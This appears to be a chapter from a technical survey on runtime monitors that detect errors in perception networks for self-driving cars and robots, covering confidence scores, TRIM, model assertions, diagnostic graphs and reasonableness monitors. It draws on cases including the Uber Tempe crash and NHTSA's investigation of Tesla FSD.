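A network's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for detecting errors. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers. Another classifier might be badly calibrated, reporting 0.55 whenever it is right and 0.52 whenever it is wrong, yet flagging every output with confidence below 0.53 would catch all its errors.

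### Disagreement

A monitor can also compare the outputs of several networks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes an ensemble as a set of models trained from different starting weights. If five of them give "pedestrian" confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.64, and the wide spread is a warning sign. A monitor that used only the first network would see 0.95 and miss the disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that requires training only one network. It runs that network many times, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and measures how much the output varies.

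When two networks give different labels to an object, at least one of them is wrong. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed often enough for disagreement to be a useful warning sign. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same shortcut and make the same mistake with high confidence.

Another option is to vary the image instead of the network. Kalita and Singh made six slight changes to each image, including a small rotation, some blur and JPEG compression. They scored each output by how often the label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. On unaltered test data, this score detected errors less well than plain confidence in every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

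Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Delta$ the list of changes that the altered image causes in the scores, the label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the margin between the top two is 2. Lowering the 5 by 1 and raising the 3 by 1 produces a tie, because the two changes add up to the margin. A flip is therefore often little more than a sign of a small margin, which a monitor could have calculated from the original output. Among images with the same margin, the size of the change predicted errors hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.515).

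The extra runs were more useful when something had corrupted the network's confidence. In one test, an attacker had altered images slightly to fool the network. The consistency score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then fooled the network much less often.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

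An image unlike anything in the training data seems a likely source of errors. To detect such images, a monitor can measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. One version uses the distance to, say, the 50th nearest training image. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how widely each direction normally varies:

$$D_c(x) = \sqrt{(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)}$$

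Here $e(x)$ is the image's embedding, $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how embeddings usually spread around their class averages. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, an image 4 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second.

Researchers call inputs that come from a different source than the training data "out-of-distribution". Such an input doesn't always produce an error, and many errors occur on familiar inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. The classifier may recognise an ape of a breed that was absent from its training data, and it may mistake an ordinary bear for an ape. Unfamiliar content guarantees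 a wrong answer only when the picture shows neither an ape nor a bear, but something else such as a meerkat or a house number.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can be a poor detector of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the classifier gets 20 of those and 38 of the 950 familiar ones wrong. An alarm for every unfamiliar image would catch 20 of the 58 errors, and 30 of the 50 alarms would be false.

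### A second network trained on past errors

Developers can train a second network to predict when the first is wrong, instead of choosing a score by hand. ConfidNet, one of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested, extends the classifier to estimate the confidence it gave the correct class. If the classifier labels a picture of a dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.90 and gives "dog" only 0.08, ConfidNet should output 0.08. Nobody knows the correct class during operation, so ConfidNet has to use the classifier's internal values to detect that the picture resembles past mistakes.

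The error predictor needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from, but an accurate classifier makes few on its training images. The predictor may also have trouble with errors caused by conditions nobody has recorded yet. It is also an opaque learned system, so its errors need diagnosis too.

### Comparing the methods on one footing

Before Jaeger and colleagues' work, separate research communities had developed these methods and compared each with its own set of alternatives, often on a narrow range of images. Some tests checked whether a score detected unfamiliar images, even when the stated purpose was to detect errors.

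Comparing AUROCs can also mislead if a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on two collections of tiny photographs, but training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore measured the error rate among the outputs a monitor lets through, averaged over all possible thresholds. With four outputs, one of them wrong, this average is 6 percent if the wrong output has the worst score and 52 percent if it has the best.

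The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The values are percentages, and lower is better. For the last two rows, the researchers mixed in pictures for which the classifier had no correct label.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Confidence averaged over dropout runs | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs like those in training | 8.6 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
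| ImageNet photographs of unseen subtypes | 10.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Biomedical images of unseen subtypes | 6.3 | 30.4 | 9.5 |
| Tiny photographs, with similar pictures of unknown classes | 23.8 | 24.0 | 21.9 |
| House numbers, with photographs of objects | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Distance did best when the new pictures belonged to classes the network had never learned. It did worse than softmax confidence on familiar classes, including new subtypes of them, which are probably a more common source of errors in practice. ConfidNet, tested on convolutional networks, halved the figure on biomedical images like those in training, from 1.0 to 0.5 percent, but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs, from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests.

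The researchers also found that many earlier comparisons may have underrated confidence as a warning sign because of rounding. Computing at the usual precision can round confidences very close to 1 to exactly 1, so outputs that had different confidences tie. On one dataset, higher precision alone raised the vision transformer's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

The comparison did not include ensembles of separately trained networks, and its convolutional networks were small. More recent work has nevertheless reached similar conclusions. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) notes that confidence can be a strong signal even in networks trained with a separate mechanism for withholding answers. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 19 existing methods on five networks, using distorted ImageNet pictures, artistic renditions and naturally difficult photographs.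 The table gives the average AUROC for some of the methods on three of the networks. CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

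On ViT-B/16, both distance scores were no better than guessing. Shin and Kim argue that such distances mostly measure how well an embedding fits one class rather than another, information the final layer has already used to compute the confidence. CANARY therefore discards the 512 directions in which embeddings vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures an embedding's distance to those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the confidence.

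The combination matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests, but the gains were small. They were largest for the networks whose confidence was least reliable. CANARY can't detect an error if the image's embedding looks typical of the wrong class. An AUROC of 0.85 means that when a correct output is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the better score about 15 percent of the time.

### Why confidence can't reveal a missed object

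A classifier gives a confidence for every image, but a detector gives one only for the objects it reports, so an object it misses has no reported confidence to check. If it reports a car at 0.92 and misses the cyclist beside it, the only confidence available is for the car, which it detected correctly. A monitor could also check candidates the detector discarded for low scores, like the pedestrian at 0.34 in the Autoware example, but the detector may not have produced a candidate for the cyclist at all.

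*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested on lidar recordings whether a detector's overall confidence is lower when it misses something. It used the highest detection score in each frame as a measure of confidence, and the AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing. The researchers think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, which makes a high top score more likely.

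### TRIM: watching the activations over time

Yatbaz and colleagues developed TRIM to look for signs of a missed object inside the detector. It monitors CenterPoint, which finds road users in lidar data, and leaves CenterPoint's weights unchanged. The best version works as follows:

1. While CenterPoint processes a lidar frame, TRIM copies the activations from two early blocks of layers, which contain 128 and 256 maps.
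2. It reduces each map to five numbers: the average, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. It combines the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds.
4. A small network with filters that slide over time turns these into a probability that CenterPoint is missing an object in the current frame.

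Using several frames may help because misses often develop gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. Earlier monitors for lidar detectors checked each frame separately.

To collect examples of misses for training this network, the researchers ran CenterPoint on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes in which people had labelled the objects twice a second. They looked only at a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. A frame counted as an error if any labelled road user in this corridor had no CenterPoint detection of the right class within 3 metres. The researchers trained TRIM on 22,507 frames and tested it on 6,019 frames from other scenes. CenterPoint had missed a road user in 918 of the test frames.

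The table compares TRIM with simpler monitors. The last column gives the share of error-free frames that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of frames with a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection confidence | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
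| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The activations contain information about misses that confidence scores don't, and the earlier frames add a little more. But at this threshold TRIM would raise false alarms on about 3,870 of the 5,101 error-free test frames. With a stricter threshold that catches only half of the misses, the false alarm rate is still 24 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a low-compute signal to combine with other evidence. Its final network takes about 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

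TRIM's performance depended more on which layers it used than on how many. Activations from a later stage of CenterPoint gave an AUROC of only 0.637, and adding them to the two early blocks lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. With all three sets of activations, TRIM also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that misses an object now will often still miss it half a second later.

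TRIM's alarm doesn't identify the missed object or its position, because reducing each map to five numbers discards the locations. The alarm may also depend partly on how crowded a scene is. Frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so a monitor could beat guessing just by recognising busy streets. Comparing frames with equal numbers of objects would show how much of TRIM's success comes from this. The tests covered only one detector and one dataset, so the results may differ with other detectors or datasets.

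### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A monitor may only need to detect that the sensors are impaired, without judging any particular output. NHTSA is investigating whether such a monitor works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which relies entirely on cameras and drives the car while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The system is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

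Four reported crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of Tesla FSD in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Without a detection, there was no low confidence score that could have served as a warning, as with the missed objects in TRIM's tests.

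Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent crashes that may be related.

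NHTSA has not concluded from this that the cars are defective. It said in March that the incidents "raise concerns" about both the original and the updated system. Its 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect" in which the system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The crashes alone can't establish how often this happens, because investigators selected them for their outcome, which excludes drives on which the system warned the driver in time or poor visibility did no harm.

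In the letter, NHTSA requests figures that would help to answer this: the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with their thresholds. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training and test data, which suggests that both versions are learned classifiers. Finally, it asks how long the system takes to detect an obstruction once it comes into view, and then to alert the driver. These times matter because a monitor could score well on correct and missed alarms but still recognise fog too late for the driver to react.

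Some of NHTSA's questions concern changes that may have made warnings rarer or less noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks why and requests any safety studies. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond.

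## Monitors that check outputs against each other

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car traveling at about 44 miles per hour struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's outputs during that time.

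| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
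| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or travel along a lane like a vehicle, when she was walking across the road.

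The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

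The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but its outputs contradicted one another, since an object can't be a vehicle, then something else, then a vehicle again. A consistency monitor compares outputs across time, sensors or modules and raises an alarm when they can't all be true, even if it can't determine which are correct.

### A rule that would have fired in Tempe

One simple consistency rule raises an alarm when an object's label changes from A to B and back to A within a few seconds. In the Tempe crash, the label had changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back to "vehicle" by 4.2 seconds before impact, three seconds before the software detected an emergency. The first label came from radar, so a rule that used only lidar labels would have fired about 0.4 seconds later, when the label went back to "other".

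At 4.2 seconds the car was about 80 metres from the point of impact. Within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres including the one-second delay.

The rule might still not have saved the pedestrian, because an alarm helps only if the car or the operator reacts to it. At that moment the software still placed her outside the car's path, and a car that braked for every roadside object with an unstable label might brake constantly. A sound to alert the operator might have been enough, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB's timeline covers only one object, so it can't show how often the rule would have fired for harmless ones.

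The rule also works only if the monitor can link successive labels to the same object. Uber's software treated the first lidar detection as a new object, so a monitor that relied on the software's tracking would have missed the first change. To catch it, the monitor would have had to match the detections itself, for example by position. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes. Gilpin later simulated the crash to test a different kind of monitor, which checks outputs against general knowledge.

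### Model assertions

Programmers often put assertions in their code, short checks that raise an error if something that should always be true is false. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) applied this idea to learned systems. A model assertion is a small function that takes a system's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number. It returns zero if it detects no problem, and higher numbers for more severe problems.

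To write a rule about changes over time, the developer specifies how to tell which outputs belong to the same object, which attributes should stay the same, such as the class, and a period $T$. By default, an object may appear or disappear at most once within $T$. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second, finds a car in frames 1 to 5, misses it in frame 6 and finds it again in frame 7. If $T$ is one second, the assertion fires because the car disappeared and reappeared in less than a second.

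Other assertions compare detections from different sensors. One projects the three-dimensional boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and checks whether they match the camera detector's boxes.

To measure precision, the researchers drew 50 random alarms from each of six assertions and checked by hand whether the system's output was wrong.

| Assertion fires when | Precision |
|---|---|
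| A vehicle in a street video disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only for a moment | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera detections of vehicles don't match | 98% |
| A heart-rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A face in one scene of TV news changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

The false alarms in the first two rows occurred when the detector was right but its boxes were matched incorrectly between frames. Even a perfect result on 50 alarms is compatible with a true precision of 94 percent. The news footage consisted of segments already known to be problematic. Precision also doesn't measure how many errors an assertion misses.

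Some errors that the video assertions found had higher confidence than 94 percent of the detector's boxes. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them. This is the main reason to use consistency checks alongside the network's own confidence scores.

Developers can also use the alarms to retrain the network. If the network misses a car in one frame, software can estimate the missing box from the frames before and after, and use it as a training label. Kang and colleagues trained a detector on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its average precision on night-time street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new labels from people.

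The assertions take little effort to write, at no more than 60 lines of code each, but they need suitable data. The researchers could not use the flicker rule on nuScenes, the driving dataset on which TRIM was later tested, because its rate of two frames a second was too low.

### Rules written as formulas

A rule such as "detections should not flicker" is imprecise, so two programmers may implement it differently. Temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules as formulas with an exact meaning, which general-purpose software can evaluate. Engineers have long used it to monitor signals such as speed. But the usual versions handle a fixed number of signals, while the number of objects in a camera image changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds expressions for "every object in this frame" and for an object's identity, class and confidence.

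Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, presented a monitor for an extended version of TQTL that can also describe the position and overlap of boxes. Slightly simplified, one of their formulas is

$$\forall x:\ \big(P(x) > 0.8 \,\wedge\, \text{inside}(x)\big) \Rightarrow \text{previous}\,\big(\exists y:\ y = x \,\wedge\, P(y) > 0.7\big)$$

In words, if the detector's confidence in an object $x$ in the current frame is above 0.8 and $x$ is well inside the picture, then the previous frame contained an object $y$ with the same identity and a confidence above 0.7.

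If a cyclist's confidence in three successive frames is 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, the third frame violates the formula. The condition about the edges prevents alarms for objects that have just entered the picture from the side. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector immediately recognises them with a confidence of 0.85, this triggers a false alarm. An object that vanishes for good never triggers an alarm, because the formula applies only to objects in the current frame. To catch that error, developers need another formula that starts from the earlier frame.

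A second formula requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30 percent. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both formulas in a driving simulator, on scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. They measured computing time, not how many errors the formulas caught. Each formula took at most about 0.6 milliseconds per frame with an average of ten objects, compared with 0.007 milliseconds with two objects. The time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in a formula, such as $x$ and $y$ here, so checking complicated rules on crowded streets could become too slow. Formulas can also refer to later frames, in which case the monitor has to wait for those frames before it can give a result.

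All of these formulas need a list of detected objects, but some robots act directly on embeddings without producing one. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extends temporal logic to these systems. An engineer defines a condition by supplying reference pictures of it. The condition holds when the embedding of the current camera image is within a set distance of the nearest reference embedding.

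In one example, the rule is that a robot arm must not be holding an object, and the distance threshold is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm. The arm has in fact grasped the object in that frame.

The result depends on the threshold, and the researchers offer a way to set it so that the monitor seldom overlooks the condition. From each of $n$ trial runs, the engineer takes the largest distance at which the condition really held. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these distances, with

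$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18. In at least 90 percent of new runs of the same kind, the monitor will detect the condition every time it holds. In a simple navigation task, switching to this threshold from one that balanced precision and recall raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

On recordings of real robot arms, the embedding monitor's average F1 score was 0.81. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. A vision-language model scored 0.39 on the same frames, but this was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024. The embedding monitor also got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings. In the fifth, the embeddings of different steps were too similar.

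The monitor can't distinguish two different situations if the network gives them nearly the same embedding, which is a serious limit for a monitor of perception. An engineer also can't tell from a distance of 0.427 what has changed in the picture, so this method loses some of the clarity that makes rules about named objects attractive.

### Diagnostic graphs

When two outputs contradict each other, a consistency rule detects an error but doesn't locate it. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a 1960s method for finding broken processors in a computer by having them test one another. The paper represents a perception system as a diagnostic graph, in which each module is a node and each consistency test is an edge between the two modules it involves. A test may check that a module's input is in a plausible range, that two detectors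 report the same obstacles, that a combined estimate fits the data behind it, or that an object has not moved impossibly far since the last frame.

Suppose a car has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a radar detector, with a test for each pair. The lidar and radar detectors report an obstacle 20 metres ahead, but the camera detector reports a clear road. The camera–lidar and camera–radar tests fail, and the lidar–radar test passes. Let $f$ be 1 for a faulty module and 0 for a sound one. Each failed test means that at least one of its two modules is faulty:

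$$f_{camera} + f_{lidar} \ge 1 \qquad f_{camera} + f_{radar} \ge 1$$

The monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that satisfies both conditions. A fault in the camera detector is enough on its own, so the monitor identifies that module. Each single fault produces a different pattern:

| Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Faulty module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera detector |
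| Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar detector |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar detector |

If all three tests fail, at least two modules are faulty, and the results don't show which. The first pattern could also occur if the lidar and radar detectors both report an obstacle that doesn't exist. The monitor rejects this explanation because it requires two faults instead of one. That is reasonable only if faults are rare and mostly independent.

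A system of $N$ modules is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faulty modules, provided there are no more than $\kappa$ of them. Three conditions together guarantee this:

1. $\kappa \le (N-1)/2$, so the faulty modules are always a minority.
2. Every module takes part in at least $\kappa$ tests.
3. For every whole number $q$ from 0 to $\kappa - 1$, any group of $N - 2\kappa + q$ modules shares tests with more than $q$ modules outside the group.

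With two modules, $\kappa$ is 0, so a test can detect a fault but can't identify which module is faulty. With three modules, $\kappa$ can be at most 1, and identifying two simultaneous faults takes at least five modules.

The guarantee assumes that a test always passes when both modules are sound and always fails when exactly one is faulty. Real tests are less reliable. If only the camera–lidar test fails in the example, these assumptions would imply that all three detectors are faulty, but a false alarm from one test is a more plausible explanation. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, therefore added a version with probabilities. If a faulty module makes a test fail with probability $d$, and a sound one does so with probability $a$, then

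$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-d)^{f_i}\,(1-a)^{1-f_i}$$

The product covers the modules in the test. Suppose $d$ is 0.9, $a$ is 0.05 and each detector is faulty 5 percent of the time. If only the camera–lidar test fails, the probability that all three detectors are sound is about 91 percent. If the camera–radar test also fails, the probability that only the camera detector is faulty is about 80 percent.

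### Testing diagnostic graphs in simulation

Antonante and colleagues tried several versions on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored its camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that merges their results. Each of the six pairs of modules had three tests: one for missing or extra obstacles, one for positions at least 2.5 metres apart, and one for different classes. In one of the ten simulated scenarios, a parked truck hid a pedestrian. Another, modelled on a Tesla crash in Taiwan, had an overturned truck on the road.

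The table shows how accurately four methods identified the faults from the test results at a single moment, in percent.

| Method | Faulty outputs | Faulty modules |
|---|---|---|
| Blame both modules whenever a test fails | 89.1 | 72.1 |
| Blame the module that engineers consider less reliable | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Find the smallest set of faults | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Find the most probable set of faults | 96.7 | 83.0 |

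The probabilistic method was best for outputs, but ranking the sensors by reliability did nearly as well, and better for modules. These figures also count every absent fault that a method correctly left out. Of the faults that were present, the probabilistic method found only about 67 percent, and 85 percent of the faults it reported were real. Adding tests that compare successive moments raised the best method's precision for outputs from about 90 to 97 percent.

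For detecting a fault without locating it, the simple rule of raising an alarm whenever any test fails was more accurate (89.1 percent) than the probabilistic method (76.7 percent), which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore use the simple rule to decide whether to be cautious, and engineers could use the probabilistic method when they examine the recordings later.

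If a test always fails when exactly one of the two outputs it compares is faulty, the mathematical guarantee is that up to three simultaneous faults can be identified in Apollo's graph. If a test may also pass in that case, the number drops to zero. The researchers made this second, more cautious assumption when they ran the smallest-set method, so its results were not guaranteed.

In an additional scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detector found the deer and the camera detector didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 8.4 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the alarm stopped when the deer left the radar's field of view, because the camera and lidar detectors both missed the deer, and a consistency monitor can't catch an error that all its sources share. The alarm resumed when the radar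 detected the deer again.

Ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather gave an average warning of 7.5 seconds and no false alarms. The gap in the alarm might be avoidable. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could account for the fact that an obstacle that has just left the radar's view is probably still there. The monitor would then compare the present outputs with recent ones as well as with one another.

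### Moving to find the fault

Diagnostic graphs work best when several sensors observe the same scene, but extra sensors can be expensive. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can work with a single camera. The method predicts the results of a set of tests under each possible fault and compares these predictions with the actual results.

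Their example is a spacecraft that works out its position near an asteroid by recognising known points on the surface. If it suddenly recognises very few, the lens may be damaged, or the camera may be pointing at a region too dark to show any detail. If both causes would produce the same result, the spacecraft can't tell them apart by looking longer, but it can turn the camera towards a sunlit region. It should then recognise points again if darkness was the cause, but many should still be missing if the lens is damaged.

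After each movement $u$ and test result $r$, the method updates the probability $w_i$ of each fault using Bayes' rule:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\; p(r \mid u, i)}{\sum_j w_j\; p(r \mid u, j)}$$

Suppose the two faults, a damaged lens and a dark region, are equally probable at first, and the spacecraft still finds few points after turning. If this result has a probability of 0.9 with a damaged lens and 0.1 with a dark region, the probability of a damaged lens rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

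The method chooses movements whose predicted results differ most among the faults and between each fault and normal operation. It also penalizes movements that stray too far from the planned path. To find a good movement, it simulates many movement sequences and explores the promising ones further.

A simulation tested this on three faults: unwanted camera rotation, a broken lens and a lack of visible detail. Six tests measured properties such as the number of recognised points, the sharpness of the image and how much of it stayed still. Every method identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. When the faults were mild, only the version that chose its movements succeeded in all three cases, and random movements worked less well. Fixed thresholds were unreliable because the same fault produced different test results from different viewpoints.

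The method assumes that only one fault is present and that engineers have already listed it. An unlisted fault would either go unnoticed or make one of the listed faults look probable. Predicting the test results also required 30 simulated examples of each fault, and real damage may look different. A car in traffic is much less free than a spacecraft to turn for a better view, but it could slow down to give its sensors more time before it reached an uncertain object.

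### The dispute over conflicting sensors

Consistency monitors treat disagreement between sensors as useful evidence, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, sees it as a source of danger. In April 2021, shortly before Tesla announced that it would remove radar from two of its models, Musk asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" His answer, which *Tesla All In for Computer Vision* also quotes, was to concentrate on vision because it is much more precise. In August 2025 he wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", according to Electrek (2025). He argued that uncertainty about which sensor to trust increases the risk, and said that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

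Musk also claimed that this problem was why Waymo's cars, which combine cameras, lidar and radar, couldn't drive on highways. Futurism replied that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports the usual objection to Tesla's approach, that a car with one type of sensor has no backup. Brad Templeton, who used to work on Google's self-driving cars, objected more specifically in CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*. He said lidar "will never fail to see a train or truck", even if it can't identify the object. "Never" is too strong if it includes the software that interprets the lidar data, since Apollo's lidar detector missed the deer. But a measured distance to a solid object is useful even when the system can't identify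 the object.

Musk's question is fair when a car has only two sources of information. Under the conditions for diagnosability, the car can't tell from their disagreement which one is wrong. A third source or a few more frames can often resolve the conflict. The car also doesn't have to decide immediately which source to trust, because it can slow down while they disagree.

After a sensor that disagrees with the camera is removed, the camera still makes errors, but they are harder to notice. In the deer scenario, the first alarm depended on the radar. In the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's cars were using no other type of sensor that could have contradicted the cameras. A car with several cameras can still compare their outputs with one another and over time, but fog or glare may affect all of them.

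The Tempe crash gives some support to both sides. The extra sensors provided evidence in time. Lidar kept detecting an object that the software couldn't identify, much as Templeton would expect. But the software had no good rule for using that evidence. It ignored unidentified objects unless they were directly in the car's path, and Uber had delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

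## Monitors that check outputs against general knowledge

A consistency monitor needs at least two outputs to compare, and it misses any error they share. If a network reports that a mailbox is crossing the street, people doubt it without checking a second sensor, because they know that mailboxes don't move on their own. A reasonableness monitor similarly checks a single output against stated general knowledge and gives a reason for its judgment.

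*Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) proposes such monitors for machines with many cooperating parts. Each part should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing, and if it can't, a part or the communication between parts has probably failed. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) describes a monitor that developers can attach to an existing system. It reads only the system's logged outputs, so it works even if the network inside is opaque or a trade secret.

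### From a sentence to a verdict

The input is a short description of a scene, such as "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor in Gilpin's thesis processes it in four steps:

1. A parser picks out the actor (the mailbox), the action (crossing), the object (the street) and any context, such as "in a hurricane".
2. The monitor looks up these words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that links words by relations such as "is a". It uses the links to assign the verb to one of five basic physical actions (ingest, expel, grasp, move or propel) and each noun to a broad category such as person, animal, plant, object, vehicle or weather.
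3. It applies rules about which categories can play which part. Only a person, an animal or a vehicle can move by itself, for example, and weather can only propel things.
4. It returns "reasonable" or "unreasonable", with an explanation that it assembles from the rules that applied.

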